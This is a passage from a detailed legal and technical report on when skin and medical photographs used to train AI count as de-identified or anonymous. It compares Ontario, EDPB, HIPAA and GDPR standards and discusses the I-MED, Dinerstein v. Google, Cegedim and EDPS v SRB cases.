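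- **No Record Isolation.** No combination of values in the data is unique to one person. A dataset with a k of 2 would pass, but the count has to include every value in the record, even those that an outsider is unlikely to know.
- **No Linkage.** Nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere, such as a patient's post on a forum.
- **No Inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about an identifiable person that could affect their rights or interests and that general knowledge would not support.

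One way to check the third criterion is to remove a person's record and see whether the conclusion still follows. If a dataset shows that a cream often fails on a certain rash, a doctor can infer that it may fail for a new patient. The doctor could draw the same conclusion with any one record removed, so the inference does not violate the criterion.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail any of them, the organisation has to investigate further, because the people may still be unidentifiable. The remaining likelihood of identification must be "insignificant" for every person in the dataset, but the EDPB does not define "insignificant" as a percentage. An attack can count as successful even if it identifies only one person.

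The EDPB relies less than Ontario does on the recipient behaving well. Ontario's table lists a lower chance of attack for people with little motivation. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because it is hard to prove, may change, and does not prevent accidental identification. It also does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, and wants contracts only to complement technical measures. A developer who lowers the estimated risk from 0.25 to 0.075 mostly through contract terms and a trusted recipient would therefore have a weaker argument in Europe.

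### Why these methods strain on photographs

Counting works best for a table with one row per patient and a few columns. Carters' *Ontario IPC Releases Updated De-Identification Guidelines to Strengthen Responsible Data Use* (2025) explains that the Ontario guidelines cover only structured data, such as spreadsheets and databases. The guidelines also assume one row per person. A dermatology collection may have a dozen images of the same patient, taken over several years.

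The bigger problem is that every photograph is unique. Even two pictures of the same forearm, taken a second apart, differ in thousands of pixels. The EDPB counts images as part of a record, so k is 1 for every patient in an image dataset, however broad the age bands. That makes 1/k equal to 1, so the formula for public releases would give every skin photograph the maximum risk. This makes no sense for a close-up of an ordinary mole that nobody else has photographed.

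The UK and EU regulators avoid this result because they do not consider a person identifiable just because their record is unique. An outsider also needs some way to get from the record to the person. Where that depends on a named reference image, the chance of success can be split in two:

chance of success = chance of having a named image of the same skin × chance of matching it correctly

Suppose an outsider can find a named photograph of the same forearm for one patient in 50. In Nurhudatiana and Kong's tests, software put the right person first in at most 66% of forearm searches. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at most about 1.3%, which is below even the 5% limit. But a hospital employee who can search the archive already has the named original, so the chances of finding a named photograph and matching it are both nearly 100%, and so is the risk.

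This calculation shows which factors affect the risk, but it is not precise enough to justify releasing a dataset. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and there seem to be no measurements of how many dermatology patients have suitable photographs online. The 66% comes from a small gallery, and an average doesn't show the higher risk to patients with distinctive tattoos.

Developers also can't assume that the risk calculated from the metadata alone holds for the whole record. If a patient group's website has pictures of all four women in the example, an outsider can compare their skin with the clinical photograph, and the risk may be much higher than 1 in 4. Even a group of 20, which corresponds to Ontario's stricter limit, may offer little protection. If software could pick one person out of 20 from skin as reliably as Gaspar Alves and colleagues' system did from chest X-rays, grouping patients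 by age and region would hardly protect anyone whose named photograph was available.

The risk also depends on the condition shown. The EDPB considers linkage less likely for records of a bodily state that changes over time, if many patients have similar values. A common rash that clears up in two weeks fits this description, but a scar or a tattoo does not. Someone who has another copy of the same photograph can still match the two, even if the rash is common and short-lived.

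Making a photograph identical to ten others would make it useless for studying a lesion, so much of the protection has to come from controlling who can see the photograph and what other information they have.

### The I-MED inquiry

Australia's privacy regulator applied this reasoning to patient images in a case involving I-MED, the country's largest diagnostic imaging network, which performs more than six million procedures a year. In September 2024, news reports alleged that I-MED had given patients' scans to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train a diagnostic model. The reports prompted concerns from the attorney-general and the Greens, according to InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup*, and the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), began preliminary inquiries.

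The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published in July 2025, found that I-MED had shared just under 30 million patient studies and a similar number of diagnostic reports between April 2020 and January 2022. A study is a complete imaging session and can include several images. The studies included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. I-MED neither told the patients nor asked for their consent, and argued that it didn't have to because the data were no longer personal information.

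Before sharing the data, I-MED separated them from its main records and scanned them with text recognition software. It replaced names, patient numbers, addresses and phone numbers with hashes, which are codes computed from the original text. It shifted dates by random amounts, grouped unusual values into large categories, and redacted text in the scans and near their edges. The contract barred Annalise.ai from passing the data on and from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable. It also required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and to tell I-MED if it received any personal information by mistake.

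The OAIC says that happened in a very small number of instances. Annalise.ai reported them, and the companies deleted or de-identified the material. OAIC staff looked at samples of the scans and other data and found no identifiable personal information.

The commissioner, Carly Kind, accepted that the data were de-identified under Australian law. The standard was a very low risk of re-identification "in the relevant release context", so the contract and the separate storage counted, along with the changes to the data. Kind acknowledged that some risk remained and closed the inquiries without further action. The report presents the case as an example of good privacy practice but does not endorse I-MED, and the OAIC can still open an investigation.

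Critics had focused on consent. In 2024, before the OAIC reported, the University of Wollongong's *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans* noted that I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with research bodies, but that only 20% of Australians read and understand such policies. The article also raised the question of how patients could choose what happens to their data. The OAIC's finding means that Australian privacy law did not require I-MED to offer them that choice.

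The report's technical evidence is also thin. It gives no group sizes or numerical estimate of risk, and describes no attempt to match the scans to named images. Staff checking samples can spot a name that the software missed, but they can't tell whether a neural network could link two chest X-rays of the same person, as Packhäuser and colleagues' network did. The finding therefore relies heavily on Annalise.ai keeping the scans to itself, and would be much harder to defend if the company had put them online.

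A skin clinic could copy I-MED's contract and storage arrangements without much change. But redacting text would not remove a face or a tattoo, so the clinic would also have to check each photograph for identifying features.

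## When does a skin photograph stop being protected under HIPAA?

HIPAA stops protecting a skin photograph once a covered entity de-identifies it by one of two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the covered entity removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of a way to identify the patient from what is left. Under Expert Determination, a specialist concludes that the risk of identification is very small. Both methods work reasonably well for the record that comes with a photograph but are harder to apply to the photograph itself, because Safe Harbor's list has only one entry for photographs and HHS has never set a numerical threshold for "very small" risk.

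The rules are in 45 CFR 164.514, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (eCFR). Under the general standard in paragraph (a), health information is not individually identifiable if it does not identify a person and there is "no reasonable basis to believe" that anyone could use it to do so. Paragraph (b) gives two methods for meeting that standard. A covered entity must use one of them and cannot just delete the name and judge the rest harmless. Paragraph (c) lets it keep a code for re-identifying patients later. As of July 2026, the section was last amended in 2013.

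### Safe Harbor

The covered entity removes the listed identifiers of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The table groups the 18 categories of identifiers and gives examples of where they could appear in a skin dataset.

| What has to go | Where it could turn up |
|---|---|
| Names | File names, a wristband in the picture |
| Places smaller than a state, with an exception for some three-digit ZIP codes | Location data from the camera, the patient's home town |
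| Dates, except the year, and exact ages over 89 | The camera's time stamp, the date of a biopsy |
| Phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses | Referral notes stored with the image |
| Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers | File names, a sticker beside the lesion |
| Identifiers and serial numbers of vehicles and devices | File data from a patient's own phone |
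| Web addresses and IP addresses | Upload logs |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints | A fingertip in a picture of hand eczema |
| Full-face photographs and "comparable images" | Pictures of acne or rosacea |
| Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | A custom tattoo |

The HIPAA version of Ellen Marsh's record shown earlier meets these requirements. The Boston clinic could have kept 021, the first three digits of her ZIP code, because more than 20,000 people live in that area. If she were 93, the clinic would have to list her as 90 or older.

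Safe Harbor's list of identifiers does not include rare diagnoses. The earlier record of a woman with a rare skin condition failed both of Ontario's limits as a public download, but it could pass this part of Safe Harbor if her region were a three-digit ZIP code area.

The clinic can keep the code P-0172 as long as it did not derive the code from information about the patient, does not use it for anything else and keeps the key secret. Her initials would not be acceptable. HHS also rules out a code that software computes from her record number without a secret key, because a recipient might be able to recover the number from it. The clinic must also remove recognisable identifiers from free text, and the same should apply to a legible label in the picture.

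After these removals, the covered entity must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from the remaining information, alone or combined with other information. HHS interprets actual knowledge as clear and direct knowledge. If a record describes a patient as the former president of the state university, the hospital must remove that detail, although occupation is not on the list. The hospital also fails the condition if it knows that the researcher receiving the data will recognise a relative, or that the press covered a patient's unusual case so widely that the record identifies the patient. A dermatology clinic would fail the condition if a developer told it that the company could name the patients by running their pictures through a face-search service.

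Under HIPAA's safe harbor method, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give a covered entity "actual knowledge" that its data could identify someone. HHS does not expect the entity to assume that every recipient could repeat those studies. A clinic can therefore know that software has matched people by the marks on their backs without having actual knowledge about its own patients. This keeps the method simple, as HHS intended, but gives the clinic little reason to look for risks.

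The condition is harder to apply when the recipient already holds a lot of other data. *New Litigation Brings De-Identification of Health Care Information Back Into the Spotlight* (2019), a law firm's newsletter on a lawsuit against Google, calls it "a thorny issue in the world of big data".

### Expert Determination

An expert can approve a dataset that keeps identifiers listed under Safe Harbor, such as exact dates, and can require the removal of details that are not listed. The expert must know and have experience with accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information unidentifiable. HHS requires no particular degree or certificate, but in an investigation it would review the expert's training and experience. A dermatologist who has never assessed re-identification risk would probably not qualify alone. A statistician might need a dermatologist's help to judge how long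 a pattern of moles lasts.

The expert must determine that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit because the same dataset can be safer in one setting than in another. It also sets no value of k for k-anonymity. An American expert could use the 0.09 risk limit for clinical trial reports, but meeting it would not automatically satisfy HIPAA.

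Like the EDPB, HHS considers features that stay the same, such as a birth date, riskier than those that change, such as a blood sugar reading. It also advises experts to check whether a record is distinctive and whether someone could match it to a source that contains names. For tabular data, HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, gender and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full birth date, gender and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half. No similar estimates seem to exist for photographs of forearms or backs, so an expert has much less evidence for judging the risk of identification.

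An expert's decision can depend on who will receive the photographs. An expert might approve photographs of backs for a small research team that has signed an agreement not to re-identify anyone, then reject the same photographs for public download. HHS lets experts consider such agreements. It also lets them approve different versions of a dataset for different recipients, provided that nobody could combine the versions to identify someone.

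The expert must document the methods and results that justify the decision, and HHS can ask to see them. The regulation does not require an expiry date, but some experts certify data only for a limited period because technology and public information change. When that period ends, copies already released do not automatically lose their de-identified status, but the covered entity needs an expert to consider whether new releases require more protection.

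The *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* is more cautious. It treats a risk analysis as valid only on the day it was done and advises publishers to consider how the risk might grow. This matters most for a public dataset, where the first expert has to allow for matching software that does not exist yet.

### What "comparable images" means for skin

In 1999, HHS proposed treating every photograph as an identifier that had to be removed from de-identified data, according to Paubox's *Is covering a patient's face with an emoji de-identification*, which draws on a journal article about clinical photography. The final rule, issued in 2000, required the removal of only full-face and comparable images. HHS had decided that the wider ban was unnecessary and that the catch-all for unique characteristics would cover any unusual photograph that identified someone in another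 way.

Neither the regulation nor the HHS guidance defines "comparable". On a narrow reading, a comparable image is one that shows a face about as well as a full-face photograph does, such as a profile. On a broad reading, it is any image, of any part of the body, that identifies a person about as well as a face would. The rule's history favours the narrow reading, and the legal experts Paubox mentions rely on the catch-all when they discuss tattoos.

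Imaging specialists first consider what a viewer or a computer could do with the picture. The MIDI Task Group wants publishers to assess every type of image for faces, fingerprints, tattoos and jewellery with writing on it. It also wants them to measure the risk from head scans that software could turn into a picture of a face. Steeg and colleagues identified people from pictures made this way, although a lawyer could argue that a scan is not a photograph of a face.

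This disagreement matters less because of the catch-all for unique identifying characteristics, since an image that is not "comparable" can still contain one. HHS describes such a characteristic as anything that distinguishes an individual and allows for identification.

A dermoscopic close-up of an ordinary mole should pass Safe Harbor, because it shows no face and very little skin. Close-ups of palms and soles are less certain to pass, because fingerprints count as biometric identifiers under the regulation, and palms and soles have similar ridges.

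Whether a cheek photograph without visible eyes is still protected depends on how much of the face it shows. A small square of skin from the middle of the cheek is probably not comparable to a full-face photograph. A picture that runs from the hairline to the chin with a black bar over the eyes probably is, because friends and relatives could still recognise the patient. The MIDI Task Group advises altering facial photographs until neither people nor face-recognition software can identify the patient, and measuring whether this has worked. The University of Miami's *De-Identification Images Best Practices* tells staff to follow Safe Harbor but also to seek the patient's consent if possible, since some risk always remains, especially with faces.

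A photograph of a tattooed arm is not de-identified if the tattoo is distinctive. A custom design, or a child's name with a birth date, is a unique characteristic that can identify the person. A small heart or anchor might be acceptable because thousands of people have one, but its position and the marks around it could still make the arm distinctive. Cropping out all tattoos would be safer than relying on a clerk to judge how original each one is.

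A photograph of a whole back covered in moles is the hardest case. In *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, Nahm, Yin and colleagues include total-body photography among the images that may capture identifiable anatomical features. A clinic could argue that a pattern of moles does not "allow for identification" unless someone has a named photograph of the same back.

The same argument would excuse fingerprints, which Safe Harbor bans from every dataset even though few people have access to a gallery of named fingerprints. A lasting pattern of moles seems close enough to a fingerprint that a clinic should not rely on Safe Harbor for photographs of the whole back. Expert Determination is the better choice because the expert can consider who will receive the picture and whether they are likely to have anything to compare it with.

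### What other laws still restrict

Once a photograph meets the requirements of either de-identification method, HIPAA no longer prevents a hospital from selling it for AI training, though HHS notes that other laws may apply. Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn't Protect Our Privacy* reports that US research institutions spend millions of dollars a year de-identifying records, and that some sell the de-identified records.

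A de-identified photograph regains HIPAA protection if the hospital or its business associate later identifies the person in it. HIPAA does not bind an ordinary AI company that identifies people in images it bought for its own use. The hospital can ban re-identification in the sales contract, but HIPAA does not require this, and the contract does not bind a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

California closes part of this gap. Its Assembly Bill 713, enacted in 2020, prohibits anyone from re-identifying patient data that meet HIPAA's de-identification standard, except for purposes such as treatment, public health, some research and testing whether the de-identification works. A contract to sell or license such data must prohibit re-identification if either party lives or does business in California. It must also prohibit the buyer from passing the data to anyone who has not accepted terms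 at least as strict. A hospital in Boston that sells de-identified skin images to a developer in San Francisco therefore needs these clauses, even though HIPAA does not require them.

Consumer law covers many photographs that never enter a medical record, such as those people upload to apps outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if an app company breaks its privacy promises. In 2023, the FTC fined the prescription discount company GoodRx $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google after promising not to (Petrie-Flom Center, *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*).

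Washington and Nevada have their own laws on consumer health data. Washington's My Health My Data Act exempts data as de-identified only if the company holding it takes reasonable steps to prevent re-identification, publicly commits not to attempt it, and binds recipients by contract to do the same. An app company therefore cannot assume that removing the 18 Safe Harbor identifiers is enough for photographs from users in Seattle. Consumers can also sue under the Washington law, which they cannot do under HIPAA.

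### *Dinerstein v. Google*

The best-known US lawsuit over hospital data and AI ended without a ruling on whether the data met HIPAA's de-identification standard. In 2017, the University of Chicago and Google began using machine learning to predict patients' future medical events. The university gave Google the records of every adult treated at its hospital from January 2010 through June 2016, according to the court's opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google* (N.D. Ill. 2020). The records included demographics, diagnoses, procedures, medications and laboratory results.

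The Chicago records also included dates of service and free-text medical notes, which the study's other data provider, the University of California, San Francisco, left out. Because of the dates, they could not have qualified under Safe Harbor. The published study described the data as "de-identified", but the contract classified them as a "Limited Data Set", which HIPAA still protects.

Matt Dinerstein, who had been an inpatient in June 2015, sued for himself and the other patients. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, as Metaverse Law notes, so he relied on state law, including claims based on the privacy promises in his hospital paperwork. He alleged that the university had obtained either no expert determination or a wrong one. He had carried a phone with Google apps during his stays, and he argued that Google could tell from such phones who entered which hospital building and when,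 and could match those visits to the dates in the records. He did not allege that Google had actually identified anyone.

The district court dismissed the case in September 2020, mostly because Dinerstein had not stated a valid claim under state law. In July 2023, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It held that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the concrete injury required to sue in federal court. According to Midpage's summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), the court considered future re-identification too speculative, partly because Google had agreed by contract not to attempt it. The court also found that a broken promise was not an injury by itself and that Dinerstein had not lost any money.

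The decision, which Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023) calls "a major win for privacy compliance officers", makes similar federal lawsuits difficult unless a patient can show that someone re-identified them or that they suffered some other concrete harm. Because the ruling was about standing, it does not establish that the records were properly de-identified, or that it is safe to give dated records to a company with location data. A hospital that shares skin photographs with a company that runs a face-search service must still satisfy HIPAA, even if its patients would struggle to sue.

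### A checklist for tables, applied to pictures

Safe Harbor's list suits tables much better than photographs. A clerk can delete a column of phone numbers in seconds, but has to look at each picture to decide whether a scar or a group of moles is unique. The list also takes little account of how permitted details can combine to identify someone. The MIDI Task Group rejects this approach for public images and does not accept any fixed set of indirect identifiers as safe to keep without a risk analysis.

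Safe Harbor can be defended as cheap and predictable. A small clinic can use it without hiring an expert, and two clinics with similar spreadsheets will usually delete the same columns. Documented re-identifications of patients from Safe Harbor data also seem to be rare. Dinerstein's complaint cited a study in which a researcher re-identified 43% of patients in records from Washington State, but she started with patients she already knew about, so the figure does not measure the risk to a typical patient. A low number of known cases is only mildly reassuring, though, because someone who identifies a neighbour or an employee has no reason to announce it.

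For skin images, the defence is strongest for close-ups, where a quick check for ridges, text and tattoos is usually enough. It is much weaker for whole-body photographs. The clinic has to interpret "comparable" and "unique" for each patient, so the method is no longer quick or predictable.

A bill in Congress would adopt much of the critics' position, but only for data outside HIPAA. Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the Health Information Privacy Reform Act in November 2025, and the Senate health committee approved a rewritten version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), the new version would require at least Expert Determination for the data it covers, so Safe Harbor alone would no longer be enough. It would also ban re-identification, with civil penalties. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 4 August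 2026 and still had to pass both chambers.

Another provision would require HHS to write rules on how the "minimum necessary" standard applies to AI. This standard limits the use of protected information to what a task requires. According to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (Budhraja, 2026), the rules would cover HIPAA-protected information and consumer data, including information used to train or operate a model. The rules would probably not affect a hospital's de-identified images, which are no longer protected information.

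Even if the bill passes, HHS would have 18 months to write the main privacy rules, and companies could challenge them in court. HHS last extended health privacy protection in 2024, with a rule on reproductive health records that a federal judge struck down about a year later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Hospitals would remain under HIPAA, so a clinic could still use Safe Harbor for its photographs, while an app company with the same photographs would need an expert.

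## When does a skin photograph stop being personal data under the GDPR?

A skin photograph stops being personal data under the GDPR when those who hold it, or are likely to get it, have no realistic way to tell whose skin it shows. The GDPR has no equivalent of HIPAA's Safe Harbor, so a hospital cannot meet this test just by deleting a fixed list of identifiers. The EU's highest court confirmed in September 2025 that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that keeps the key but not for a recipient who cannot get it. The ruling helps developers less with photographs than with tables, because a face or a tattoo can identify a patient without the key.

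### The test in Article 4 and Recital 26

Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an "identified or identifiable natural person". A medical photograph nearly always relates to the patient, and the EDPB lists a picture of a person among its examples. Disputes about skin images are therefore about whether the patient is identifiable.

The EDPB interprets identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. For example, if an app company recognises a returning user by the moles on her arm and shows her a higher insurance price, it has identified her even if it never learns her name.

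Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the GDPR, sets the test for whether a person is "identifiable". The test considers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller or by someone else. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and foreseeable developments. A photograph that nobody could link to a person in 2016 may therefore be personal data today.

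Article 4(5) defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute them to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. Under Recital 26, pseudonymised data count as information on an identifiable person if someone could use that additional information to attribute them to a person.

Lawyers have read that sentence in two ways. Under the absolute approach, coded photographs are personal data for everyone as long as a key exists anywhere. Under the relative approach, they are personal data only for those who could realistically get the key or identify the patient by other means.

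### When a photograph is also health or biometric data

If a clinical photograph is personal data, it is almost always health data too. Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data about a person's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. A picture of psoriasis meets this definition even without a written diagnosis. A picture labelled "benign mole" also meets it, because a benign finding is still information about the patient's health. An ordinary beach photograph probably does not become health data until someone uses it to assess the person's skin.

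Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The controller also needs an ordinary lawful basis.

Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, photographs are not automatically biometric data. Article 4(14) requires "specific technical processing" of physical characteristics that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. A picture of acne in a hospital archive is therefore not biometric data just because it shows a face. If a company converts the face into a numerical template and compares it with other faces, the template is biometric data. The same should apply to data that software extracts from people's moles to recognise them.

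Article 9 restricts biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Training a model to recognise melanoma does not have that purpose. Software that looks for the same patient in two datasets, as Gaspar Alves and colleagues' system did with X-rays, comes closer to that purpose, even if the developer only wants to remove duplicates. This distinction matters less for clinical photographs, because Article 9 already covers them as health data.

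### From *Breyer* to *EDPS v SRB*

In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when data counts as personal. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal websites storing his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The government could not identify him from the number, but his internet provider could.

The Court considered whether the government had lawful and realistic means of combining the IP address with the internet provider's subscriber data. German law let a website operator that had suffered a cyberattack turn to the authorities, who could then get the subscriber's identity from the provider. This was enough to make the address personal data for the government. The Court also said that a means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is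 insignificant.

Under *Breyer*, any legal way to obtain the key matters for a developer that holds coded skin photographs. If the contract lets the developer ask the hospital for a patient's name in a safety investigation, the developer will struggle to argue that the key is inaccessible.

Two later cases considered whether people who receive data can identify the person it concerns. In *Scania* (2023), the Court held that a vehicle identification number can be personal data for a manufacturer that makes it available to others who can identify the vehicle's owner. In *OC v Commission* (2024), the Court considered a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, because journalists were its intended readers and had better research skills than most people.

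*EDPS v SRB* applied this reasoning to pseudonymised data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, resolved Banco Popular Español in 2017 and then invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, agreed with them.

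According to the press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that pseudonymised data are personal data "in all cases and for every person". Pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, in which case the data are not personal for that recipient. The court decided the case under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way the GDPR does.

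The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty is part of the relationship between the person and the controller who collects the data, so the Court assessed it from the controller's side at the time of collection. The SRB knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back, according to the notice *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

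A hospital in Lyon would have to tell patients that it shares their images with a developer, even if it argued, as I-MED did in Australia, that the images were no longer personal information. The hospital knows who the patient is when it takes the forearm photograph, so its privacy notice must name the developer or at least describe that kind of recipient. If the hospital plans the project only after taking the photograph, the GDPR generally requires it to inform patients before using their data for the new purpose.

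### The hospital, the developer and the public

Suppose the Lyon hospital replaces patients' names with codes such as P-0172, keeps the key and sends the photographs out.

| Who has the photographs | Are they personal data for that holder? |
|---|---|
| The hospital | Yes, because it has the key and the named originals |
| A firm that labels lesions on the hospital's behalf | Yes, even if the firm sees only codes |
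| A developer training its own product | Only if it can realistically identify patients, or is likely to pass the images to someone who can |
| Anyone who downloads a public release | It depends on what they can compare the images with, and some of them may have a great deal |

The second row follows from the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines. Data that are personal for a controller are also personal for its processor, because otherwise a hospital could escape the GDPR by outsourcing. The guidelines give a contrasting example in which a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts do not identify anyone by themselves, the institute decides what to do with them, and the data never return to the hospital. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute then depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients.

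The condition about not returning data is a problem for medical AI. If the developer's model flags P-0172's "benign" mole as a likely melanoma, the developer will want to warn the hospital so that a doctor can call the patient back. But the warning would give information about P-0172 to the only organisation that can look up the code, which would make that information personal data for the developer too. If the hospital and the developer expect such warnings, they should plan for the GDPR to apply from the start.

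A developer must also consider skills it could easily obtain from others. In another of the EDPB's examples, a business partner lacks the expertise for a re-identification technique but could easily hire someone who has it, so the assessment of whether the partner can identify people must include that technique. Likewise, a start-up with no face-recognition engineers can pay for a face-search subscription.

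Data that would otherwise be anonymous can remain personal if the original records are poorly secured. The EDPB describes a media company that wants to share data with a public authority while keeping the original sources on poorly protected servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, which obeys the law, but not for criminals who might intercept them and then break into the servers. The company therefore decides to improve its security before testing again whether the data are anonymous. A hospital with a history of break-ins has the same problem, since its archive contains every original photograph with a name attached.

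Public release is much harder to justify. As in *OC v Commission*, the hospital has to consider the kinds of people who will see the images, including journalists and patients' former partners. The EDPB also treats data as personal for an organisation that passes them on if they are reasonably likely to reach someone who may be able to identify the person. A developer that puts a photograph of a recognisable tattoo online cannot defend itself by saying that its own staff did not recognise the tattoo.

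After an unremarkable photograph is released, hospital staff could download it and match it to the original in their archive. The draft guidelines accept that data can be anonymous for some holders while the controller keeps the originals. They therefore stop short of the strict reading, under which no copied photograph could be anonymous to the public until the hospital deleted its own. But they also include rogue employees among the people who might identify someone, so a hospital would need to show that its staff are very unlikely to match the images.

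The photographs are personal data for the hospital when it prepares and sends them, whether or not they are personal data for the developer. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) notes that anonymisation is itself processing under the GDPR. The hospital therefore needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception to anonymise the photographs, and should tell patients about it.

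### Patients who can be identified without the key

The relative approach works best when the key is the only way to identify the patient. A blood test result with a random code can meet this condition, but a photograph often does not.

If a coded photograph shows a whole face, withholding the key does very little to hide the patient's identity. The photograph probably does not meet the definition of pseudonymised data in Article 4(5), because the developer can attribute it to the patient without any information from the hospital. A free face-search website may be enough to name the patient, so developers should treat such photographs as personal data.

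For a photograph of a forearm with one mole, the answer depends more on the developer. A small company with no other pictures of the patient would struggle to identify her, but a technology company that stores users' photographs under their names might already have pictures of her forearm. The same coded file could therefore be anonymous for the first company and personal data for the second. If the technology company bought the small one, the file could become personal data even though its contents hadn't changed.

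The developer might argue that the law prohibits it from running such a search, so under *Breyer* the search does not count. Article 9 would make most attempts to identify patients from their faces unlawful. The EDPB assumes that people follow the law unless there is evidence of a real risk that they won't, such as poor enforcement, large gains from breaking the rule or earlier breaches in similar situations. The argument seems reasonable for a European developer whose staff can view images only on a monitored system. It is weak for a public download, because people all over the world can use face-search websites.

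A specific ban on re-identification is more convincing than a general one. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a draft text from the negotiations over changes to the GDPR. One of its recitals cites Article 61(3) of the European Health Data Space Regulation, which prohibits approved users of health data from re-identifying patients. This ban could help a developer that gets its photographs through the European Health Data Space, but it does not make a face harder to recognise.

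One overlooked picture can also bring a whole collection under the GDPR, because the EDPB treats a mixed dataset as personal data unless the organisation handles its personal and anonymous parts separately. For example, if 200 of 10,000 patients have a photograph with a recognisable face, tattoo or wristband, and reviewers find 99% of those patients, they miss two and the GDPR applies to the entire collection. Keeping close-ups apart from photographs of limbs and faces is therefore safer, because a mistake in one set does not affect the other.

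### What regulators made of coded records

For years, European regulators mostly took the absolute approach. Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* explains that, in the case of that name, the EDPS argued that the comments sent to Deloitte should always count as personal data because the SRB had the key. The EDPB joined the case in support of the EDPS, while the European Commission supported the SRB.

The EDPB took a similar position in its draft pseudonymisation guidelines of January 2025. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that the draft treated pseudonymised data as personal data if anyone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual. The EDPB presented pseudonymisation as a safeguard that helps organisations comply with the GDPR, not as an exemption from it.

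In September 2024, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Cegedim Santé €800,000 in a case about coded medical records that the company considered anonymous. Cegedim Santé sells software that doctors use to run their practices. It had invited some of them to join an "observatory", which passed patient data to the company's clients for studies and statistics. The records included details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and sick leave.

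The CNIL disagreed. Each patient of a given doctor had a unique code, so anyone with the data could link a patient's visits over time into a detailed medical history. The CNIL concluded that someone could isolate a patient in the data and then identify them by reasonable means. The records were therefore pseudonymised health data, and Cegedim Santé should have either obtained the CNIL's authorisation to hold them or complied with its standard for health data warehouses. Part of the fine was for a separate problem, the software's automatic collection of patients' reimbursement histories.

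The CNIL's decision came a year before *EDPS v SRB*, but that ruling would probably not have changed the outcome. Besides the key in a doctor's office, the CNIL considered how much the records revealed and how easily someone could link them, and both factors remain relevant under the relative approach.

Skin datasets often contain patient codes such as P-0172 so that developers can keep all of one patient's pictures in either the training set or the test set. A hospital can sort the pictures itself and delete the codes before sending them. The developer still gets a fair test, and nobody can use a code to follow a patient from one visit to the next. Software might still match some of the pictures to each other.

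*EDPS v SRB* forced the EDPB to reconsider. To inform its work on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, it held an online event on 12 December 2025 with 115 participants from industry, universities, public bodies and elsewhere, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 adopt the relative approach and cite the ruling throughout. The pseudonymisation guidelines were still not final in early 2026, so the January 2025 draft is best read with the ruling.

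The newer guidelines let a controller choose between two ways of applying the relative approach. It can assess each likely holder's ability to identify the patients separately, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach, or it can take a simplified approach and ask whether anyone could identify them. The simplified approach is stricter than the law requires, because it may treat data as personal for a holder who could never identify anyone. Stephenson Harwood considers it the more defensible starting point for organisations that have sensitive information or know little about their recipients' abilities, and both conditions apply to a clinic that wants to put skin photographs online.

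### For and against the relative approach

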